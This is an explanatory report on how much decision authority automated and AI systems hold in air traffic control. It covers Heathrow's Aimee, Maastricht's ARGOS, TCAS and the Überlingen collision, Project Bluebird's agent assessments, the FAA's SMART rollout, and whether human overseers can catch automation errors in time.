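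The controller issues the clearance, but their ability to check Aimee's alerts depends on what else they can see. On a clear day, they could spot a wrong alert by looking out of the window. In cloud, which is when NATS wants to use Aimee, they cannot see the runway, and radar is the main independent check. If controllers still waited for radar to confirm every alert, they would lose much of the time Aimee is supposed to save. When Aimee fails to report that the runway is clear, the next aircraft may have to abandon its approach, but if it wrongly reports a clear runway, the controller may clear an aircraft to land on top of another.

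There is little public evidence on how often this would happen. Andy Taylor of NATS told Avionics International in 2020 that the team had analysed more than 40,000 arrivals with good results, but he didn't give an error rate. Even if there were no errors in 40,000 arrivals, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 13,000 at 95% confidence, or roughly one error in every three weeks of Heathrow landings. Taylor also said low-visibility procedures were the next thing to examine. Ground-level cameras can see a clear runway fairly easily when the tower is in cloud, but fog on the runway obscures their view too.

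NATS hoped to put Aimee into service as early as 2019. In October 2023, Searidge's Marco Rueckert was still describing a trial. He noted in *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers* that the responsible regulator must approve any such system before operational use. Scientific American was still reporting tests in 2025. Aimee's alerts have therefore not yet become a routine basis for landing clearances at Heathrow. Approval of a new safety system can take years, so the delay does not necessarily mean that Aimee has failed.

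### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre's future system would display the available conflict-free solutions, recommend the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out autonomously.

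The original idea was a system that could handle traffic in the quiet hours between 01:00 and 03:00, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a set of slides from Maastricht. ARGOS sends each aircraft directly to its exit point where it can, climbs it as soon as possible and brings it down as late as possible, provided the paths remain free of conflict. The required distance between aircraft increases the further ahead the system predicts, because small errors in speed or wind add up. In Hendrickx's later slides, it is 5 nautical miles at the present moment, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The 2019 slides gave 5.5 miles at one minute and 6.5 miles at eight.

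In complex traffic, ARGOS would advise the controller, who would decide on the clearance. For basic flights, such as aircraft crossing at a steady high altitude, ARGOS could choose the clearance and send it by data link. Basic flights may make up less of the day's work than this suggests, since 80% of Maastricht's traffic is climbing or descending.

EUROCONTROL's descriptions of the controller's position in basic traffic are hard to reconcile. The 2019 slides state that the controller would be "barely in the loop" and unaware of some decisions, but Parys and Hendrickx write in *MUAC CONOPS 2030* that the software would work under controllers' full control and supervision. A controller who does not know about a clearance cannot refuse it. The controller would still decide which flights to hand over and could take one back, which is a real power but a weaker one than deciding each clearance.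 As justification, the slides state that controllers already do not follow every aircraft all the time and that ARGOS would bring them back in when necessary.

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) make a reasonable argument for dividing the traffic this way in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*. They would rather give each flight wholly to the controller or wholly to the software, so that controllers keep doing complete pieces of work and stay in practice. In the usual alternative, software proposes a solution for every conflict and the controller approves it. They object that checking a proposal properly can take as long as solving the problem from scratch, and that as the software takes on more tasks, the controller becomes a monitor who rarely acts.

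Six Maastricht controllers tried delegating flights to simple rule-based software in a simulator. Each controller handled the same 95 minutes of traffic, with 104 flights, and could delegate any flight or take it back at any time. The software kept delegated flights apart from one another by changing their altitudes. The controller had to resolve conflicts between delegated and manual flights, because the software had no information about the controller's plans.

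After ten minutes of training, the controllers said they had very little trust in the software, but they still delegated most of the traffic to it, keeping flights under manual control for only 23% of the total flight time. Most largely ignored the suggested division of flights. One delegated a lone manual flight because it was difficult to handle among automated ones. Another began redirecting flights by hand after about an hour and called this a test of the automation, though de Rooij and colleagues suspected boredom. The result suggests that controllers given the final say over delegation may use it to hand over most of their work, even to software they distrust. It cannot show that the arrangement is safe, because the study tested only six people in a simulator with no wind, no radio calls and instant pilot responses.

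Carvell and colleagues confirm that ARGOS is a prototype and not in operation, so Maastricht's controllers still issue the clearances. De Rooij and colleagues attribute the present limit on automation to law and certification, which leave ultimate responsibility with the human controller. In a slide presentation, Hendrickx anticipates that greater automation would shift liability from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and its basis from negligence to product defects.

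### Where the controller's authority ends

Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. American regulations add that in an emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any flight rule as far as needed to meet the emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 37,000 feet, the crew starts descending and tells the controller as soon as it can. The controller then moves other aircraft out of the way.

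The pilot's authority covers only their own aircraft. A pilot can refuse an order to descend into a thunderstorm but cannot clear the aircraft through a level that another aircraft is using, and usually knows little about the surrounding traffic. In ordinary flight, the pilot therefore complies with the clearance or asks for a different one. The controller and the pilot each have final authority over different decisions, and the system works because they rarely have a disagreement too urgent to resolve by radio.

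TCAS handles conflicts that are too urgent to wait for a controller. It works independently of ground systems, interrogating the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimating the time to their closest approach. The crew first gets a warning that traffic is near. If the danger continues, TCAS issues an order, formally called a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

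Because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's advisories, a crew that does the opposite of its own is worse off than if neither aircraft had TCAS, since the other aircraft, obeying its advisory, will move in the same vertical direction.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying a party of mostly children from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, in airspace that the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide controlled from Zurich. The aircraft collided, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing.

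Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
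| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, and the controller does not take it in |

The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and descended. On the Tupolev, a crew member pointed out that TCAS had ordered a climb, but the crew had already begun to descend and continued. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders, and the Tupolev's crew did not report theirs. He was trying to separate the aircraft by sending the Tupolev down and did not know that the Boeing was also descending.

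The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual treated TCAS as an addition to the controller's instructions. A crew trained that way had some reason to believe the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar.

Technicians in Zurich were working on the radar system, which was running in a fallback mode that left the controller without the visual conflict alert. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup line had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

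One of the two controllers on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice Skyguide had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies. He was also busy with a late arrival for Friedrichshafen, which he couldn't coordinate with the airport because the telephone was faulty. He had full authority over both aircraft throughout, but he noticed the conflict too late to be sure of restoring separation. The BFU named his late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS order as the immediate causes. It listed Skyguide's staffing and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation's rules as systemic causes.

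Since a change in November 2003, International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory. Once a pilot reports one, the controller must not try to alter that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre until the aircraft returns to its clearance or receives a new one.

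The controller never stood trial. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him. In September 2007, a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth employee. The court held the four criminally responsible mainly for the conditions in which the controller had been working, although none of them had spoken to either aircraft.

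Überlingen is a difficult case for the view that a human should always make the final decision. A controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its pilot decided to keep descending despite the software's order to climb. Obeying that order would very probably have saved everyone. ICAO responded by settling in advance which order a crew should obey. People still made that decision, but they made it for every future encounter, so a pilot who receives an advisory today has very little left to decide. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the crew watches.

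The case for giving software this much authority is strong but narrow. TCAS addresses one danger, for less than a minute, with a choice between a few vertical manoeuvres. Its information is fresher than the controller's radar, and there is no time for discussion. It also depends on both crews following its instructions, which favours a fixed rule over case-by-case judgement. None of this applies to a program that plans a whole sector half an hour ahead. TCAS also had a flaw at Überlingen, where its function for reversing instructions when one aircraft did not comply did not activate as the two aircraft descended together. Engineers later revised the logic.

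### Putting software through a controllers' course

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tried to find out how close software is to being fit to issue clearances. Carvell and colleagues adapted NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers to create Machine Basic Training. Two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, could practise on about 30 simulated exercises. The examiners kept the final exercises hidden until the test, as with human trainees.

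The course has 39 objectives that instructors measure through practical work, such as identifying separation problems. The agents faced only some of these. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers concentrated on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and left out communication and human factors. The agents sent their clearances through a software interface and never had to catch an error in a pilot's readback. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed beforehand, so the agents had to follow them but not negotiate them.

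An instructor watched each of an agent's three 30-minute runs, wrote a report and marked each area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the three reports together and gave the overall grades. There is no fixed pass mark, but a trainee must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The assessor can forgive a small, isolated mistake, but a pattern of errors can mean failure.

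| Agent and date | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon, the optimiser, passed once, partly because its programmers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Hawk, the rules-based agent, improved after its programmers acted on the instructors' comments. In January, three of its aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one so badly that it involved two other sectors. By August, every aircraft reached its level, and Hawk had begun to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, as instructors teach.

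Grades like these are useful only if instructors broadly agree. To test this, the researchers replayed 19 scenarios, some under human trainees and some under agents, and at least seven instructors scored each one independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W was 0.64. Both measure how similarly the instructors ranked the runs, with 1 meaning identical rankings and values near 0 meaning no agreement. The two are nearly the same measurement, since with seven instructors a W of 0.64 implies an average correlation of about 0.58.

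Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, which is a little generous. The agreement is far better than chance, and the instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading humans. But two instructors watching the same run could still give noticeably different marks, so it is sensible that a separate assessor reads the written evidence before giving the final grade. A decision about live traffic would call for more runs and more examiners.

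### Why safe distances were not enough

Both agents kept the aircraft apart but failed on safety, because instructors hold them to the same fail-safe standard as trainees. The course calls meeting this standard "ensuring" separation, rather than just "maintaining" it.

Suppose one aircraft is at 30,000 feet and another below it needs to climb to 34,000 across its path. A controller can clear the lower aircraft to 29,000 feet and wait until the two have passed. If the radio then fails, the lower aircraft levels off below the other. The controller could instead clear it straight to 34,000 feet, intending to turn it away a minute later. If the turn comes on time, the radar record shows an adequate distance between them. If the radio fails or the pilot is slow to answer, the lower aircraft may climb into the other one.

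Falcon's assessor found several situations in which safety was not ensured. Hawk's assessor counted seven errors in 90 minutes: six failures to ensure separation and one clearance that was unsafe when issued, with the necessary headings added only afterwards. Seven is a lot under this strict marking, in which a single perceived safety error can severely reduce a trainee's grade.

The final distance between two aircraft is therefore a weak test of whether a program should have authority to issue clearances. A simulation plays out one version of events, in which the pilots happened to respond and the radio worked. The examiner also has to ask what each clearance would have led to if the pilots had not responded or the radio had failed. In 2002, the Zurich controller got no reply to his first order to descend and had to repeat it. A program that depends on prompt replies could have an excellent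 record for months before a reply failed to come.

Even a program that passed all four areas would have shown only some of the skills of a good beginner, in a fictional sector and without having to talk to anyone. The basic course is the start of a controller's training, and trainees later work with live traffic under supervision before they control a sector alone.

### What has followed from Bluebird

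To check the simulator's accuracy, the researchers replayed clearances from real trainees' sessions in the three test exercises and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths. Instructors thought deviations within these limits were unlikely to alter the planned conflicts, and the team checked the remaining aircraft by hand. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (De Ath and Everson, 2026) presents a model of real airspace, the area handled by the London Area Control Centre, with a structured case for its accuracy and an interface through which controllers can assess agents. NATS (2026) reported in January that it had used a platform based on this technology to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

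A newer rules-based agent, Mallard, addresses the safety failure by simulating each plan before issuing any clearance. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules-based agents usually assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar situation, although solving one conflict can create a worse one further on. Mallard projects the traffic up to an hour ahead, then repeats the projection with different winds and slow pilots, and with 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives further instructions. If two aircraft come too close in any of these versions, Mallard tries another plan.

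Kent and colleagues simplify the airspace to make so much simulation feasible. Aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so Mallard chooses among lanes, levels and speeds instead of every possible heading. Mallard links each clearance to the conflict it addresses and the standard technique behind it, which gives a controller something specific to check. This makes it easier to oversee than an optimiser that produces an odd-looking path. However, it would need airspace organised in this way, and its safety checks can only account for problems that the simulation includes.

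Kent and colleagues report only preliminary results. Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and British controllers who walked through its reasoning found it similar to their own. Carvell and colleagues have not yet tested Mallard with the trainee assessment, but plan to once it is mature.

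## Who decides when AI plans the flow of traffic

Software that could issue clearances is still in simulators, but the FAA already uses AI at an earlier stage, when traffic managers plan routes and departure times. Its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART) began limited operations around Washington on 21 September 2026, and the agency extended it to the airspace of all 22 en-route centers on 10 November. SMART recommends changes, and people accept or reject them. How much that authority matters depends on whether they can check the recommendations and on what would happen if they refused.

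### What SMART predicts

The Boston company Air Space Intelligence (ASI) is supplying two connected products, according to the FAA's contract announcement of 22 June, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will be the main system of the national Command Center, where it will estimate traffic and compare it with capacity. SMART is an addition to FMDS that proposes ways to prevent congestion, mostly before aircraft depart. The price of $875 million covers both products over 12 years, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, though news reports often give it as the price of SMART alone.

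SMART draws on about 200 data streams. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* lists weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing among them. SMART predicts where demand will exceed capacity, as existing flow software does, and looks for other routes or times. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and updates its recommendations through the day.

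Accounts differ widely on how far ahead the software can look. In April, Transportation Secretary Duffy told CBS News that it could spot a problem 45 days ahead and solve it by moving some flights five to ten minutes. Daleo, in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, gives six months as the longest forecast. At the launch, the FAA spoke of hours, days and weeks. The software's job changes with the range. Nobody can forecast a thunderstorm 45 days ahead, so at that range the software can do little more than compare airline schedules with the number of flights an airport normally handles. A few hours ahead, it can propose routes around storms, but people have much less time to argue about them.

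The first uses were modest. Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the FAA would begin by rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said at the launch that the agency was also making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advisories to the Command Center.

*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by 10 November the FAA had credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. This amounts to three or four flights a day in a region whose three main airports handle about 2,000 take-offs and landings a day. The figures suggest that the tool can find useful shortcuts, but they come from the agency that bought it, include only changes that people adopted, and leave out any delay to other flights. Managers also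 steered flights around storms before SMART existed, so a fair comparison would be with the routes they would have chosen without it.

### One recommendation, from the model to the cockpit

Suppose the flight from Philadelphia to Chicago is due to leave this afternoon, with storms forecast over northern Ohio. SMART proposes a route farther south, through the airspace of the Washington and Indianapolis centers, and a departure seven minutes earlier.

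The recommendation first goes to a team of specialists near Washington. According to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, their office is staffed around the clock. If they approve the change, it goes to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards it to the facilities that control the airspace. Local managers make the final decision on whether to apply it, according to UA.News' *FAA expands AI tool to airspace of 22 US centers*. The airline then has to plan the flight on the new route, and controllers have to clear it.

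| Who | What they can refuse |
|---|---|
| Specialist at the SMART office | Can decide not to pass the recommendation on |
| Traffic manager at the Command Center | Can withhold approval of a measure that crosses from one facility to another |
| Leaders of the local facility | Can "accept or pass", in the FAA's words |
| Airline dispatcher | Can turn down a recommended route or ask for another, but has to follow a required one, delay the flight or cancel it |
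| Controller | Can change the route at any time to keep aircraft apart |
| Pilot | Can refuse a clearance and ask for another |

The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground and shares responsibility for it with the captain, knows things that the FAA's staff may not. The aircraft might not have enough fuel for the longer route, or leaving seven minutes early might strand 20 connecting passengers. The FAA's fact sheet describes a process in which the agency and airlines agree on routes and times. That is probably accurate for changes made weeks ahead, because airlines set their own schedules at most American airports. But on a stormy afternoon, the FAA can impose a delay or a reroute, which leaves the airline fewer choices.

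Giving six people some power to refuse is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because each can reasonably assume that someone earlier has checked the forecast. Those later in the chain are also less likely to know why the software made its proposal. A controller in Indianapolis sees an aircraft on a filed route and has no particular reason to ask who suggested it.

### Testing the developer's claim

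Phillip Buckendorf, ASI's chief executive, told NPR that "the machine never makes a decision" (*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, carried by KUNR). He said the AI does the computation and the traffic manager is "the decider".

In the narrow sense, this fits everything the FAA has published. SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the computer systems behind controllers' radar screens, according to Duffy in Ryan (2026), *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, so it cannot change a clearance or route on a controller's screen by itself. Someone has to act on its recommendation, which puts SMART at about Level 1B on EASA's scale.

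The software still shapes the manager's decision by selecting which problems to display and which solutions to offer. If it fails to predict that two streams of traffic will meet over Indiana, the manager gets no recommendation to accept or refuse. If the best solution is to hold four flights at the gate but the software proposes only reroutes, the manager may never consider holding them. A good traffic manager would notice some of these omissions, especially while still using the older tools alongside SMART.

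A useful test of whether managers really judge the recommendations would record how many they accept, how long they spend on each, and how often they catch a bad one that testers have planted. It would also compare their decisions with plans that other managers made without the software. A high acceptance rate alone would prove little, since it could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody reads them carefully.

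In a letter dated 9 October, lawmakers asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden recommendations in its traffic management log (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Buckendorf is right that the managers hold the authority to decide, but without such a record, neither he nor his critics can show how much the managers exercise it.

### Too many recommendations to check

At three or four reroutes a day, a specialist has time to examine each one. But Buckendorf wants to find the best path for every flight in the United States, which has about 44,000 a day. If SMART suggested changes to just 1% of them, specialists would receive 440 recommendations a day, or about one every three minutes around the clock. At 5%, they would receive one every 40 seconds on average, and most would arrive together when the weather turned bad.

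Properly checking the Philadelphia reroute means looking at the storm forecast and at predicted traffic in several centers, which takes longer than 40 seconds. The FAA could hire more specialists, have them glance at small changes and look closely at large ones, or have people check totals, such as whether any sector would exceed its limit. These are sensible ways to use limited time, but for changes that get only a glance, the software's recommendation would in effect be the decision. Systemic oversight would then have to catch patterns such as a tendency to delay the same small airport every Friday.

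Complex plans are also hard for a manager to evaluate. It is easy to see why one flight should avoid a storm, but a plan that moves 60 flights by a few minutes each may be better overall even though no single change has an obvious reason. The manager can confirm that the plan meets its limits without being able to tell whether a much simpler one would have done nearly as well.

### When refusing one change disturbs the rest

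Suppose SMART predicts 22 aircraft in a sector over Ohio that can handle 18, and proposes sending four south. Managers at Indianapolis accept three and refuse the fourth because they are short of staff. That leaves 19 aircraft in the Ohio sector, one too many. Either the controllers there accept the extra work, or someone finds another flight to move, which may belong to a different airline and may have passengers already on board.

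The local manager has the right to refuse one part of a plan, but the parts depend on one another. To see what a refusal would do elsewhere, the manager has to ask colleagues or ask the software for a new plan. Refusals cause more disruption when the plan has less spare capacity, so a manager with mild doubts is likely to give in. Leaving some spare capacity in each sector would make refusals less disruptive, but it would sacrifice some of the efficiency that the FAA is paying for. The agency could also let facilities enter their own limits before the software makes its plan, so that Indianapolis would have to object less often.

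Airlines also have an interest in how the software spreads the delay. A plan that minimises total delay may keep moving the same carrier's flights because they are the most convenient to move. A dispatcher who sees only that carrier's flights can complain about the pattern but cannot easily show that a fairer plan exists.

### The traffic a controller inherits

Controllers remain responsible for separation, but the plan determines how many aircraft they have to separate. If it sends too many south, the Indianapolis controller can turn or slow them, and the supervisor can ask for restrictions on further arrivals. But neither can send the aircraft back to Philadelphia, and the people who could have refused the plan in time were working elsewhere.

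SMART uses staffing data to judge how much traffic a facility can handle, so its plan could go wrong when that data is out of date. If a controller goes home ill at noon and the data does not show it until two, the software may schedule a full load of traffic for a sector that has just lost its second controller. The local managers know about the absence, which is a good argument for giving them the final say over the plan.

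The FAA expects SMART to ease controllers' workload and increase airspace capacity. Both can happen, but if airlines fill the added capacity with more flights, some of the work the software saved controllers will return. The lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists can override a recommendation after local leaders have accepted it. They were right to ask, because the FAA's description of the review process stops at local leadership. Controllers can always change one aircraft's route for safety, but that gives them little say in how many aircraft arrive.

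### The dispute over the rollout

The Transportation Department mainly argues that SMART is too limited to be dangerous. Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Davis describes it as predictive rather than generative, meaning that it forecasts traffic instead of writing text like a chatbot. This weakens House Democrats' complaint that it could "hallucinate" safety-critical information. But a forecasting model can still be badly wrong, and a wrong forecast on a neat map is no easier to spot than a false statement made up by a chatbot.

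WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that Bedford also told a Senate hearing the FAA should manage traffic instead of relying on airlines to "schedule however they want". Airlines for America, the trade association of the large carriers, still supports SMART. It called the project one of the boldest the FAA has taken on in decades, and its chief executive, Chris Sununu, said airlines were coordinating closely with the agency. Some in the industry were less confident in private, and the lawmakers' letter quotes airline officials who told Politico before the launch that the tool was not "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

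The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, neither endorsed nor condemned SMART. It said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, so it could not speak to the effect on its members. Nelson points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that the union's absence does not show that the FAA skipped testing. But controllers know which routes look good on a map but cause trouble in practice, and leaving their union out made that knowledge harder to use.

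Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for an immediate suspension on the day of the launch and said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs". By 2 October, he was less worried. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, attributed this to "a good conversation" with Bedford about what the tool does. A week later, Beyer still co-led the letter asking for a pause. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he wanted the FAA to show through controllers' feedback and independently verified tests that SMART was safe, and to publish the findings. The conversation with Bedford had apparently reassured him more about the tool's purpose than about the evidence for it.

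The letter's signatories also asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact under the White House memorandum on federal AI. They pointed out that this category includes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". The department could reply that SMART only gives advice and does not control traffic, but if it accepted the label, the memorandum's minimum practices would apply. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and FMDS.

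The FAA went ahead with the national expansion on 10 November. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first, but only 50 days had passed. Department officials say they tested the system in phases and trained employees before expanding it. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats replied that they had seen no substantive proof that the system had been validated, and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. They asked for answers by 30 November. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA told Reuters it would respond to them directly.

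Some of the criticism overstates the danger. Members of Congress keep mentioning the 2025 collision near Washington, but SMART does not do the work that failed there, which was keeping two aircraft apart over a span of minutes. Their request for the test results is much harder to dismiss. If the FAA has a signed safety assessment, publishing it would take little effort and answer several of their questions.

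### What fallback requires

The November letter also asked what would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. A fallback is how work continues when an automated system fails or is switched off. A British failure in 2023 shows how much a fallback has to cover.

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that NATS uses to receive flight plans stopped working. The system used conventional software, with no machine learning. An airline had filed a valid plan for a flight across British airspace, and two waypoints on its route, one in North Dakota and one in northern France, shared the code DVL. The software mixed them up and could not identify which part of the route lay in British airspace. It shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software, and shut down too. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

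Controllers still had their radar and radios, along with about four hours of flight plans that the system had already processed. Staff had to enter the rest by hand and could manage about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred when the system did it. If airlines needed 400 plans an hour, the backlog would grow by 340 every hour. NATS therefore had to restrict the number of flights. Engineers restored the system that afternoon, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and lasted for days.

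The independent review commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, published its final report in November 2024, with 34 recommendations. It found that the engineer was on call at home, could not fix the fault remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. Staff waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help. The review also found that NATS, airlines and airports had done too little joint planning for a failure of this size.

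The people in charge had full authority all day and used it to keep the skies safe by limiting the number of aircraft, but they lacked the capacity to handle normal traffic. A manual fallback that handles 15% of normal traffic is enough only if someone can quickly remove the other 85%, which disrupts passengers' travel. The backup computer gave no protection against this fault because it was a copy of the main one.

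Two failures in American air traffic control illustrated this in autumn 2026, though neither involved AI. On the day SMART launched, a circuit failed at the FAA's Philadelphia facility, and officials who tried to switch to the backup line found that a construction crew had accidentally cut it. Then, on 13 November, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours, with over 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused the failure (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause, which is believable because SMART isn't connected to the control systems.

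For now, the fallback for SMART is fairly simple, because managers can return to the tools they used in August. Falling back will get harder. FMDS is due to replace the older Traffic Flow Management System, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, and airlines may start scheduling flights assuming that SMART will fit them in. The FAA would then need to know how many flights its managers can plan without the software, and how quickly it could cut traffic to that number. Managers would also need regular practice at planning without it.

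SMART could also fail less visibly than the British system did. The NATS software stopped, so everyone knew within minutes that something was wrong. A forecasting system with a faulty weather feed might keep producing plausible plans all afternoon, and no fallback would begin until a person noticed.

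## Whether a controller can catch an automated error in time

A controller may have only a minute or two to notice a problem with a clearance proposed by software and look into it, while a traffic manager who doubts a forecast may have an hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why noticing problems gets harder as automation improves.

Designers automate the tasks they understand well, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operator, including the hardest cases and the job of watching for failures. Operators stay in practice through routine work, so losing it leaves them less skilled at the hard cases. Watching is also difficult, because attention to a screen on which little happens fades within about half an hour. If an organisation bought the computer because it decides faster or better than people, nobody can easily check its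 decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument also applies to a radar sector. If software resolves 99 conflicts out of 100, the controller has to resolve the remaining one, perhaps because a thunderstorm has ruled out the usual solutions. The controller will have resolved very few others that week.

More reliable automation can be safer overall even if controllers catch a smaller share of its failures. In a hypothetical example, a program fails twice a day and the controller catches 95% of the failures, so about 37 a year are missed. If a better program fails twice a year and the controller catches half of the failures, one a year is missed. It would be a mistake to assume that the controller will still catch 95% once failures become rare.

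### Four problems that need different remedies

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is about to happen. In 1995, the psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting them into the near future. Even without automation, a controller back from a break may see two aircraft at 35,000 feet and understand that both are heading for the same waypoint, but not work out that they will reach it in the same minute.

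Automation bias affects decisions: it can lead a controller to give too little weight to evidence they already have against a software recommendation. For example, a controller might issue a direct route that the software recommends even though the flight strip on the desk shows that a military area on that route is active.

Complacency affects where people look. If a conflict-detection tool has been right for months, a controller may scan the sector less often and never see a pair of aircraft that the tool has missed. This overlaps with trusting the tool too much when it gives no alert, because either can lead the controller to miss the conflict. But reminding controllers to weigh the evidence does not help if they have not seen it.

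Skill loss can remain hidden until the automation stops. A controller whose software has sequenced arrivals for two years may notice at once that it has failed and know where every aircraft is, but still take too long to sequence them by hand. This controller needs regular practice at the task, and a better display would do little to help.

### What fits into 101 seconds

Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each, as in the earlier example, but only 32 nautical miles apart, are closing at 16 miles a minute. They would reach the 5-mile limit in about 101 seconds and collide after 120. Suppose the software managing them has missed the conflict, and the controller first learns of it from a conflict alert.

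The table shows one way the time could be divided if the controller decides to have one aircraft climb 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. The 15 seconds for understanding and deciding come from a workshop reported in Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues' *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026). Controllers there thought 10 seconds was better than 5, and 15 better still, for vetoing a digital assistant's routine action. The other values are assumptions.

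| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 | 96 |
| Understand which aircraft are converging | 10 | 86 |
| Decide on a climb and check that the level is free | 5 | 81 |
| Transmit the clearance | 5 | 76 |
| Hear the read-back | 5 | 71 |
| Aircraft response: crew starts the climb | 10 | 61 |
| Aircraft response: aircraft gains 1,000 feet | 40 | 21 |

A controller can easily lose the remaining 21 seconds. At Überlingen, the controller repeated his order to descend 14 seconds after first giving it. A sudden event can also disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). If the alert startled a controller for that long, almost none of the 21 seconds would be left.

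A turn works less well here. By the time the crew begins to manoeuvre, the aircraft are about 21 miles apart. If one of them then turns 30 degrees at a 25-degree bank, they will pass about 4.5 miles apart, slightly inside the limit. Turning both would keep them far enough apart, but it takes a second radio call and read-back.

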